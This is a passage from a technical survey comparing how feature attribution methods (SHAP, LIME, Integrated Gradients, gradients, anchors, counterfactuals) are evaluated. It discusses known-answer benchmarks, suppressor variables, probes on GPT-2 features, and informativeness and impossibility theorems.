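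The rankings also didn't carry over to natural language. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the methods to RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, and checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on in a parse of the sentence. A baseline of zeros, one of the worst for brackets, was among the best here, scoring 0.75 with the Shapley interaction index and 0.74 with Shapley-Taylor. The highest score, 0.76, came from group ablation with a padding symbol as the baseline. The correct interactions are unknown in this test, because RoBERTa may judge grammar without relying on the relations in the parse.

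## Can tests with known answers settle the comparison?

The grammar test for RoBERTa had no known answer, but researchers can construct a test that has one by building a dataset or a model in which the important features are known in advance. They then explain the model's predictions with methods from every family and check the scores against the known features.

Even when researchers build the data themselves, a model may learn to use features other than the ones they planted. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) give an example in *OpenXAI*, which presents a benchmark for attribution methods. The labels depend only on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, so a model can predict the labels accurately from C and D alone. An explanation that correctly names C and D would then fail a test that expects A and B. Researchers therefore also have to make sure that the model uses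 the planted features.

### Planting features that a model has to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made classifiers rely on a known feature by making every other feature useless. They kept each image's label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. At r = 0.5 the new labels are random, so nothing in the original image can predict them. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to the images with one of the two new labels. A classifier that ignores the artefact should be right only half the time, so one that is right more than 95% of the time must be using it.

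The images showed pairs of easily confused bird species, and the artefacts were watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, Zhou and colleagues added up the absolute attribution scores and calculated the share that fell inside the region the artefact could alter. They expected nearly 100%. SHAP came closest, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image and random scores would therefore give 40%. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse, and no method came close to 100% for every artefact. The methods also detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although its absence is equally informative to the model.

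Not all of the shortfall is error. The design guarantees that the model's accuracy comes from the artefact, but the output may still shift slightly with the bird's plumage without changing the predicted species. Small, correct scores for thousands of plumage pixels can add up to a large share, especially when the measure ignores their signs.

An earlier benchmark, BAM, relied on a comparison between two models. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, made 100,000 images by pasting one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog, into one of ten kinds of scene. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network to guessing and left the second as accurate as before, so the object's pixels should receive more attribution in the first. Yang and Kim used three measures:

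- how much more attribution the object receives in the object network than in the scene network
- how often, in the scene network, a pasted object receives less attribution than the scenery it covers
- how often a region's attribution changes by less than 10% when a dog-like patch covers it, after an optimiser has adjusted the patch to leave the output almost unchanged

Grad-CAM did well on all three. The plain gradient did well on the second and third but poorly on the first. Most of the other methods, including Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, gave the patch much more attribution than the original region in over 80% of images. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because Yang and Kim counted only positive scores. If some pixels in the patch raise the output by 5 and others lower it by 5, the output stays the same, but a correct explanation still gives the patch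 5 units of positive attribution.

Zhou and colleagues also object that, in an experiment where dogs appeared only in some scenes, the scene network could have ignored the dogs and relied on the scenery. But Yang and Kim had checked whether the network used the dogs. When dogs had appeared only in bamboo forests during training, removing the dog lowered accuracy on those forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs had appeared in every scene, removing the dog lowered it only from 95% to 93%.

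The rankings from both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they are based on the image classifiers and software settings of their time. The BAM evaluation also left out Shapley and surrogate methods.

### Setting a model's weights by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand, which removed the remaining doubt about what a model had learned. Each network has one kind of behaviour, just as a software unit test checks one function. In the interaction networks, a categorical feature sets the weight of a numerical one. For example, a client's age group might determine how much salary counts towards a credit score. In the cancellation networks, one feature switches off the effect of another.

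Even when the model is fully known, the correct scores still have to be defined. Lee and colleagues set features to a baseline of zero in a fixed order and record how much the output changes at each step. Suppose a model multiplies a number x by 1 when the category c is 0 and by 3 when c is 1. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. The benchmark removes x first, which lowers the output to 0, and then c, which changes nothing, so the correct scores for x and c are (6, 0). The opposite order would give (2, 4), and the Shapley value is the average of the two, (4, 2). The Shapley value therefore fails the test even though it does not misdescribe the network. For cancellation, the benchmark removes the category first.

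The mean squared errors on the hand-set networks were:

| Method | Interaction | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| Shapley value, by sampling orders | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.470 |
| LIME | 0.099 | 0.179 |

The gradient methods' failure on cancellation matters under most definitions. If x would add 6 and c cancels it, the benchmark's answer is (6, −6) and the Shapley value is (3, −3). In the hand-set network, the gradient is zero once the cancellation takes effect, so the gradient methods give (0, 0), and a reader would not learn that either feature had any effect. KernelSHAP also has a large error, but it estimates the same Shapley values as the sampling method, so most of the gap between the two is probably estimation error.

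The benchmark also exposed a software fault. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features 0, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied to the wrong output, and the error fell to 0 when they corrected it. They could find this fault without deciding how to divide a joint effect, because these features had no effect on the probabilities.

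### A feature that only cancels noise

A score of 0 for irrelevant features looks like an answer that everyone could accept. But a feature can be irrelevant to the model or to the thing the model predicts, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case where the two come apart. The class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

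x₁ = z + n₁ and x₂ = n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are normally distributed noise, independent of the class but correlated with each other. x₂ contains no information about the class, so a classifier given only x₂ could do no better than chance. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable if it still improves predictions when combined with other features.

To see why it does, let both noise terms have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A classifier that subtracts b times x₂ from x₁ computes

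x₁ − bx₂ = z + (n₁ − bn₂)

The class signal z is the same for every b, so the best b minimizes the noise variance, 1 − 1.6b + b². The minimum is 0.36, at b = 0.8. The best linear classifier is therefore f = x₁ − 0.8x₂, with a positive output predicting class +1. Using x₂ raises its accuracy from 84% to 95%. In general, the best b is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so x₂ receives some weight whenever the noise terms are correlated. If x₂ varies much less than n₁, its weight can exceed that of x₁.

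At the input (2, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0), the methods score x₂ as follows:

| Method | Calculation for x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weight | −0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | Weight times distance from the baseline | −1.6 |
| Shapley value, marginal rule | Weight times distance from the average | −1.6 |
| Shapley value, conditional rule | Average gain over both orders | −0.47 |
| Average output given x₂ | Mean of f over cases with x₂ = 2 | 0 |
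| Linear pattern | Covariance of x₂ with the output | 0 |

LIME's score is also non-zero, since its coefficients are roughly proportional to the weights of a linear model. Wilming and colleagues give a formula for Integrated Gradients that contains squared values. This formula is wrong for a linear model, but the correct score is also non-zero. They find the same for permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when the values of one feature are shuffled), partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations. Removal tests also count x₂ as important, so an explanation would score better on them for ranking it highly.

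Besides those in the last two rows of the table, the methods that give exactly 0 include PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use correlations in the training data to pass a signal back through a network. They give 0 because, when x₂ is 2, n₁ averages 1.6 and the classifier subtracts 1.6, so the average output is 0. This average is the pure effect under the conditional rule in the grid of Fumagalli and colleagues. The conditional Shapley value uses the same correlations but isn't 0, because it also counts what x₂ adds once x₁ is present.

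Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested attribution methods on 100 sets of 64-pixel images. The class affected pixels in the two left corners and a noise pattern affected pixels in the two upper corners, so the upper right contained only noise. They measured how often a class-related pixel scored higher than an unrelated one, where guessing gives 0.5. With the strongest class signal, LIME reached only about 0.6 and SHAP did moderately well, while the linear pattern and PatternNet came close to 1. Some methods gave the noise in the upper right more importance than the class signal in the lower left.

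### Is a score for the noise-canceling feature a mistake?

In their paper on the 64-pixel images, Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model's decision from features that are statistically linked to the target. They argue that a method should highlight only features with such a link, since people who are told a feature is important assume it has one. In their example, a disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs between them. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

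On the other reading, the score is correct because the model does use the feature. Raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output of f by 0.8. A score of 0 would hide this kind of dependence from an auditor checking whether a diagnostic model uses the patient's sex. Faithfulness concerns the model's behaviour, so by that standard the non-zero scores are right, and the clinician is wrong to read them as facts about the disease. A scientist searching for causes of a disease, by contrast, would do better with a method that gives x₂ a score of 0.

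The requirement of a statistical link is also too strict for some models. Suppose a class is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. The two coins together determine the class, but the requirement would rule out both because neither coin alone has any link to it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of the two-feature problem that their definition considers features one at a time and that non-linear cases need further work.

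### Using a linear model's coefficients as the answer

OpenXAI tests explanations against the model itself. For logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues use the model's coefficients as the correct explanation and compare them with each method's scores. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) propose a competing method and object that this test favors gradient methods and LIME. The results largely support their objection, but the test favors methods that measure rates of change rather than the whole gradient family.

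A coefficient is a rate, so the comparison has the same bias as the model recovery criterion of Han and colleagues. A benchmark from climate science, *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), instead uses the contributions of each feature to a known function as the answer. The table compares its results with OpenXAI's on home equity credit applications, where OpenXAI's measure is the share of feature pairs in the correct order and random scores get 0.5:

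| Method | OpenXAI: order of coefficients | Climate benchmark: correlation with contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | About 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | About 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | About 0.8 |
| LIME | 0.923 | – |
| SHAP | 0.603 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.599 | About 0.8 |

The gradient is perfect on one benchmark and useless on the other, while gradient times input ranks near the bottom on the first and at the top on the second. Integrated Gradients seems to do well on both, but its usual formula multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline, so it could not match the order of the coefficients for every applicant. OpenXAI probably used a version without the multiplication, which for a linear model is the same as the gradient.

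OpenXAI's other faithfulness measures don't independently support its ranking, because they also test rates of change. They add a little normally distributed noise to the highest- or lowest-ranked features and record how much the prediction changes.

The known answer in the climate benchmark describes the function that generated the data rather than the model trained on it. Gradient times input correlated at about 0.8 with this answer when it explained a neural network, but at only about 0.55 when it explained a linear regression, which predicted less well. The method's attributions are exact for a linear model, so the lower correlation reflects what the regression failed to learn.

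### Measuring effects inside a language model

Instead of constructing the known answer, researchers can measure it by intervening on a trained model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.

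The attribution methods explained the probes. To measure a feature's effect, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased it inside GPT-2 and recorded how far the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features and calculated rank correlations between the attribution scores and the effects, once for their sizes and once with their signs:

| Probe | Scores | Size of effect | Signed effect |
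|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Network | Size of probe weights | −0.011 | – |

An asterisk marks the correlations that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports four such results for the linear probe, but three of them are a single result, because SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are identical there. On the network probe, these three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more than any of them correlated with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

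The low correlations are weaker evidence about the methods, because the scores explain a probe while the effects come from GPT-2, which may use the same features differently. Even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail this test. Increasing a feature by a set amount also measures a rate of change, which suits the probe weights better than contribution scores.

The signed SHAP results are also unreliable for the linear probe. Each score is the feature's weight times the gap between the feature's average over 2,000 test sentences and its average over 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from random parts of the same dataset, so the gap is close to zero and its sign depends largely on chance. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlations between SHAP's signed scores and the effect of switching each feature off were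 still low but positive, averaging 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the network probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP scored 0.792 at picking out the features whose activity had changed, where guessing scores 0.5. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, SHAP scored 0.520. Part of the difference may be because the added word comes almost at the end of the sentence, where they calculated the attributions.

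All of these results come from one layer of one small model on one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the main test on ten random samples of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

Yang and Kim accept that success on constructed images doesn't guarantee success on real ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. XAI-Units provides a counterexample. Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data they had used to test their hand-set networks. On cancellation, Integrated Gradients' error fell from 0.175 on the hand-set network to 0.060 on the trained ones, slightly below the sampled Shapley value's 0.068. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so the gradient rarely disappears completely.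 On interactions, Integrated Gradients' error rose from 0.000 to 0.084, slightly above the Shapley value's 0.074. The two methods swapped order on both tests, but the differences between them on the trained networks were smaller than the variation between training runs.

The benchmark's language-model test has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". A good explanation of that reply should put most of the attribution on this word. In the version with more intensive training, occlusion scored a perfect 1.000, the sampled Shapley value 0.669, LIME 0.367 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. But this version solved only 8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 50% for the original model. The other version kept its mathematical ability, but no method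 scored above 0.08 on it. The methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but their scores were easy to tell apart only on the version that was less like an ordinary model.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using constructed tests in a more limited way, to rehearse a particular investigation. A hospital that suspects that its X-ray classifier relies on timestamps could first train a similar classifier that has to use them, and check which attribution methods reveal that reliance. The rehearsal should use the same kind of artefact the hospital suspects, because in their experiments a method that found watermarks would often miss blurring or a change of hue.

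## Can explanations be compared by what they let a user conclude?

A loan applicant who sees a high score for debt will probably conclude that paying off some debt would help. This conclusion is about the model's output at a different input. An analyst can therefore compare explanations by the conclusions they support, without first deciding which scores are correct. The comparison can also include explanations without attribution scores, such as anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below $30,000 and a past bankruptcy", together with its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as the input being explained. A counterfactual is another input, usually a nearby one, that gets a different label.

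### Which models remain possible

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from what the user already knows, which they write as a class F of functions that contains the model f. F might be all decision trees, for example. The prediction at an input x₀ rules out part of F, and the explanation may rule out more:

- F_predict contains the functions in F that have the same output as f at x₀.
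- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the explanation of f at x₀ is also valid.

If the two sets are equal, the explanation is trivial. For example, an explanation that only repeats the prediction is trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model.

Ruling out a single function is of little use, so the main test is stricter. It compares the labelings, or lists of outputs, that the functions in F_explain and F_predict can produce on n random inputs. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, F_explain allows fewer labelings than F_predict. A method is informative for F if this condition holds for every model in F and almost every x₀ once n is large enough. It is fully uninformative if, for every model in F and almost every x₀, the condition holds for no n.

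The gradient of a decision tree passes the weak test but fails the strict one. It is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at a cut, so a gradient of zero at x₀ rules out only trees with a cut exactly there. Any of those trees would give the same output on the sample if its cut were moved slightly, so the user learns nothing about the predictions.

A user's prior knowledge can matter more than the explanation. In the running example, f = 3x₁ + 6x₁x₂², the output at (1, 1) is 9. If the user knows that the slope in x₁ always lies between −20 and 20, they can conclude that the output at (1.1, 1) lies between 7 and 11. Learning that the slope at (1, 1) is 9 doesn't narrow this range, because the slope could jump to almost 20 or −20 right next to the input. But if the user also knows that the slope changes by at most 30 per unit of x₁, the linear prediction of 9.9 is off by at most 30 × 0.1²/2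 = 0.15, so the output must lie between 9.75 and 10.05.

### Flexible models defeat most explanations

Günther and colleagues prove the same pattern for four kinds of explanation. SHAP means the exact Shapley value with the marginal value function:

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slopes; all polynomials | Functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
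| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slopes, if the user also gets the counterfactual's output |
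| Closest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The proof for gradients starts with any function g that agrees with f at x₀, and any random sample. With probability 1, no sample point equals x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains no sample points. A new function can equal f in the middle of the ball and g outside it, with a smooth transition in between. This function has f's output and gradient at x₀ and g's outputs on the whole sample, so every labeling that was possible before the explanation is still possible. The construction fails if slopes can change only at a limited rate, because f's slope at x₀ then affects the outputs around it.

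SHAP's failure is less obvious than the gradient's because SHAP depends on the model's outputs across much more of the input space. With the marginal rule, the scores at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x₀. When features are continuous, a random sample almost surely contains no such points. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sample point in its own tiny leaf and give it any output while keeping the SHAP scores unchanged. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so a large sample can take up all of them, leaving none to keep the SHAP scores unchanged.

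The result for sums of one-feature trees is the most surprising, since SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution in these models. But it gives that contribution at only one value of the feature, and a tree of unlimited depth can have any output at the next value.

Correlated data can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models. Günther and colleagues consider functions of two features that are always equal. The functions are constant on each cell of a grid and average zero over the data. The marginal rule evaluates the model at points such as (1, 0), which never occur. Changing a function's outputs at those points can produce any SHAP scores without changing its predictions on real data.

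Collecting more explanations doesn't change the negative results, as long as the number is finite and the anchors don't overlap. The theorem concerns what a user can rule out with certainty, so it doesn't contradict the common practice of averaging SHAP scores over many predictions to understand a model as a whole. A hundred similar explanations could still make some models much less probable than others, which the framework doesn't yet cover.

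Closest counterfactuals and perfect anchors are informative because each comes with a guarantee about a whole region. If the closest input with a different label is 2 units from x₀, every input nearer than that has the same label as x₀. Software rarely provides this guarantee because it searches for counterfactuals with heuristics that may miss the closest one. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient also becomes informative if the user has a similar guarantee that it is stable around the input.

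### The verdict covers every family

The theorems mostly cover different methods on different classes, so they allow few direct comparisons. Trees of depth 3 are an exception, because SHAP is informative for them and the gradient is not.

For differentiable functions, the gradient proof extends to the other families. Occlusion, the single-baseline Shapley value, the Harsanyi dividends and LIME with a finite number of altered copies all use the model's output at a finite set of points. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost surely misses all of these points, so the new function can equal f near them and g elsewhere. For Integrated Gradients with two or more features, the new function can equal f in a thin tube around the line from the baseline to the input and g elsewhere. All of these methods are therefore fully uninformative for differentiable functions, even the Harsanyi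 dividends, which exactly reproduce the model's output on every mask.

The same argument applies to a plain list of 20,000 inputs with their outputs, which nobody would call useless. The argument shows that a user needs more knowledge of the model to draw firm conclusions from any finite set of facts about it. Because the verdict "uninformative" covers such a large class, it is no reason to prefer one method to another.

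### Telling two behaviors apart

An informative explanation might still not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, therefore fix the question first and treat the user's decision as a statistical test. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases near the input, and may use only the attribution scores to decide. Two numbers describe how well a decision rule does:

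- specificity is the lowest probability of answering "rises" over all the models that rise
- sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "falls" over all the models that fall

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both. Always answering "falls" has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two numbers add up to 1 in both cases, and the theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

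specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This theorem uses "linear" in a narrower sense than usual, requiring that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and the marginal Shapley value meet this condition. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional Shapley value but leave the proof to future work.

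The theorem has two assumptions. First, the baseline, or at least some of the baseline data, must lie outside the neighborhood that the question is about. Second, the class of models must include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

A one-feature example shows why a user can't infer a model's behavior near the input from these scores. Take the input x = 2, the baseline 0, and the models 1.5x and 4.5x − 1.5x². Both models output 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 3 in both. But at x = 2, the first model has a slope of 1.5 and the second has a slope of −1.5. The general proof likewise fixes the function near the input and adjusts it farther away to give the score any desired value.

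From the score of 3, the user can conclude that the output at the baseline is 0. If the user also knows a limit on the slopes, this narrows the possible outputs near the baseline, so the score is informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues. But it doesn't help a user decide whether to raise or lower x. The theorem is also stronger in one respect than the no free lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, because the failure occurs in the neighborhood the user asks about.

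Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. In recourse, a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the outcome. In the search for spurious features, an analyst wants to know whether the model's output depends on a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, a conclusion that doesn't follow for a flexible model.

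### Is the failure only a worst case?

Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over all models, so a single unusual model could make them low. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study averages over simple models. In one example, the model is ax² − x, evaluated at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, a complete score is a/4 − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens for about 31% of the models.

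They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether each method's scores predicted the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

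The comparison on tabular data puts SHAP and Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage because both tasks concern small changes. The version of LIME in the experiment measured a rate of change, as C-LIME does, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients measure contributions. In a linear model, a feature's contribution has the opposite sign to its rate of change whenever the feature lies below the baseline. The rule in the recourse task predicted a rise whenever a feature's score exceeded a threshold, so with the average as the baseline, it may do no better than guessing. Dividing each contribution by the feature's difference from the baseline would correct this.

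The results for Integrated Gradients fit this account. A baseline with every feature at its minimum, where a feature's distance from the baseline can't be negative, generally did better than a baseline at the average. The theorem doesn't have this problem, because it allows the user to process the scores in any way.

Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that the gradient perfectly detects whether a model reacts to a feature, as long as the changes are small enough. In their proof, how small depends on the model. For one fixed size of change, a model can be flat at the input and steep just beside it, so the claim needs a limit on how fast slopes change, as in the theorem of Günther and colleagues. With that limit, the methods do differ in what they let a user conclude. If slopes change by at most 3 per unit, a gradient of 1.5 guarantees that the output keeps rising for the next 0.5 units. The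 complete score of 3 can't distinguish the two models above, even though both respect the limit.

### Asking the model directly

If the question is specific enough, the user may not need an attribution method. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ, an analyst can set it to n random values in that range and run the model each time. Suppose that the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range and that its slope never exceeds L. The output must then differ from its original value over a stretch of about 2ε/L, and each run has a chance of 2ε/(Lδ) of landing there. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this test has a specificity of 1 and

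sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For a change in output of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and a slope limit of 1, each run has a 40% chance of success, so five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. If the change occurs only at the very end of the range, the chance per run is half as large and the analyst needs about 11 runs for about the same sensitivity. By comparison, each SHAP explanation for tables in the experiments used about 50,000 model runs (500 sampled sets of features times 100 background examples), although these runs scored all the features at once.

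Direct testing takes many more runs when many features change together, because the chance of a hit shrinks exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The result also applies only to the question the analyst chose to test. The test needs the slope limit L as well, because without one a model's output could change sharply between any two tested values. The comparison with complete methods is still fair on this point, since the impossibility theorem also holds for models with limited slopes.

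### Same explanation, same prediction

An older approach looks at real inputs instead of possible models. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, ask whether an explanation is enough to recover the predicted label. They use the example of a classifier that labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and explains this with "contains a zebra". Their two measures are

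- consistency: the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same label
- sufficiency: the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same label

A photograph with both a zebra and a baobab tree might get the explanation "contains a baobab tree". The photograph then counts towards the sufficiency of the explanation "contains a zebra", but not towards its consistency. Both measures depend on how often each kind of input occurs in practice. Averaging either measure over inputs gives a score for the whole method.

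For anchors, average sufficiency equals average precision. Higher precision can mean that a rule applies to fewer people. In an experiment on census data, Dasgupta and colleagues explained one person's predicted income with two anchors. The looser rule applied to 7,438 people in the test data and had a sufficiency of 0.95. The stricter rule had a sufficiency of 0.98 but applied to only 1,690.

Sufficiency is hard to define for attribution scores, because nothing in a list such as (6, 3) determines which other inputs it applies to, so this comparison uses only consistency. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. LIME is not perfectly consistent. In one example where the label depends on whether two features have the same sign, LIME gives the same scores at (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5),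 which have different labels. The gradient isn't perfectly consistent either, because adding a constant to a model changes its output but not its slopes.

SHAP's perfect consistency is weak evidence in its favor, because any complete method with a fixed baseline is also perfectly consistent, including a rule that always gives the whole change to the first feature. So is an explanation that only repeats the prediction, which Günther and colleagues classify as trivial. SHAP can be perfectly consistent and still fail on informativeness for the same deep tree, because consistency measures how well the explanation encodes the prediction and informativeness measures what it adds to the prediction.

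### Estimating consistency from a sample

An analyst who can't derive a method's consistency has to estimate it. For each input in a sample, Dasgupta and colleagues take the other inputs with the same explanation and calculate the share that also have the same label. They average these shares over the sample, counting an input whose explanation occurs only once as 0. Suppose four applicants get explanation A, three of them refused and one accepted, and a fifth gets explanation B. Each refused applicant contributes 2/3 and the other two contribute 0, so the estimate is 2/5.

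The estimate is too low when most explanations are unique, and correcting this takes a sample several times larger than the number of distinct explanations. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves, which explains its own predictions perfectly, the estimate reached 0.9 only with 4,300 examples. If every explanation is different, no sample is large enough. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two methods, with consistencies of 1 and 0.5, that no finite sample can tell apart.

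Attribution scores are nearly always unique, so SHAP's estimated consistency was at most 0.03 on all six datasets, despite its true value of 1. Making the scores coarser raises the estimate, but the comparison with LIME then depends on how the analyst does it:

| Form of the scores | SHAP, census data | LIME, census data | SHAP, bank marketing | LIME, bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
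| Rounded down to one decimal | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Signs only | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Signs of the top five features | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

SHAP does better than LIME when the analyst rounds the scores, but worse when the analyst keeps only their signs. One likely reason is that SHAP's sign patterns repeated less often, which the estimator penalizes.

These values also need a baseline, because an explanation that is identical for everyone still has a consistency of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 if 80% of people get the same prediction. The ranking of methods also depends on the mix of people. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other.

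### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A user may also want to draw conclusions about the data or about future versions of a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of correlated features can't have all three of these properties:

- faithful: if a feature has a higher score than another in a model, it ranks higher
- stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce
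- complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties

"Stable" and "complete" have unusual meanings in this theorem. Stability usually concerns small changes to one model's input, and completeness usually concerns the sum of the scores.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are almost always equal. The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ then predict almost equally well, and the random seed may determine which one training produces. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second, so no single ranking is faithful to both. The theorem assumes only that training can produce two models whose faithful rankings put the features in opposite orders. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem.

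Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In simulated data, the order of two features with a correlation of 0.9 differed between training runs 18.7% of the time. Averaging the scores of 25 models reduced this to 3.7%.

They list several cases in which the theorem does not apply. Training can be deterministic, so that it always produces the same model, or it can have a built-in preference for certain features. The ranking can allow ties, which averaging over many models produces when two features are interchangeable. One feature can also have a clearly larger effect than the other, but their results conflict on how large the difference must be. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effects of 0.2, the order changes 48% of the time in one experiment and never in another.

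They also treat uncorrelated features as an exception, but their symmetry argument doesn't rely on correlation. If two independent features have exactly equal effects, either one can still rank first by chance. Correlation makes this much more likely for features whose effects differ.

When comparing families, the most important way to avoid the theorem is to explain one fixed model, because then only one set of scores exists. An applicant refused by a particular model needs to know about that model, and an average over 25 others could mislead them. When the question is about all the models that training might produce, the theorem applies equally to every family, because the proof doesn't depend on how a method calculates its scores.

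### How much an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but far from sufficient for a useful explanation. An explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around the input, and the test doesn't identify what the user has learned. An earlier version of their definition numerically compared how well the functions in each set could fit random labels, but they used the comparison only to check whether the fit became worse. They call measuring the amount of information the natural next step.

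The running example shows what such a measure could look like. Assume again that the slope in x₁ lies between −20 and 20 and changes by at most 30 per unit. The table gives the outputs that remain possible at one point near the input (1, 1) and one far from it:

| What the user knows | Output at (1.1, 1) | Output at (0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction, 9 | 7 to 11 | −9 to 27 |
| Also the gradient for x₁, 9 | 9.75 to 10.05 | −7 to 13 |
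| Also the occlusion score for x₁, 9 | 8.3 to 11 | −0.4 to 2 |
| The true output | 9.9 | 0.9 |

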